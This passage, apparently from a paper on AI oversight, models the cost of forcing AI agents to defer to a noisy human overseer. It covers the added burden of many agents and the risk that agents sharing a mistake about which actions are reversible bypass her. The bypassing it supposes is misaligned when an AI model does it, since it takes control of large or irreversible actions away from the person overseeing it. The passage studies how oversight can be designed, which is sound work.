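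Under the noisy human's formula, leaving a decision to her loses at most 0.28β on average compared with choosing correctly, while an agent that wrongly bypasses her can lose the whole value of what it destroys. This favours forced deference for large or irreversible actions, provided that she does make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If she approves requests without reading them, her errors could lose as much as the agents'. Giving her the agents' evidence along with the question would help only if she had time to use it.

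A group makes that harder, because every agent that always asks adds to her work. If β rose in proportion to the number of questions, doubling the number of agents would double both the number of decisions and the largest average loss per decision, quadrupling the largest total loss. Designers could force deference only for actions that nobody can undo. But if the agents decide which actions those are, a shared mistake about what is reversible would let them bypass her again.
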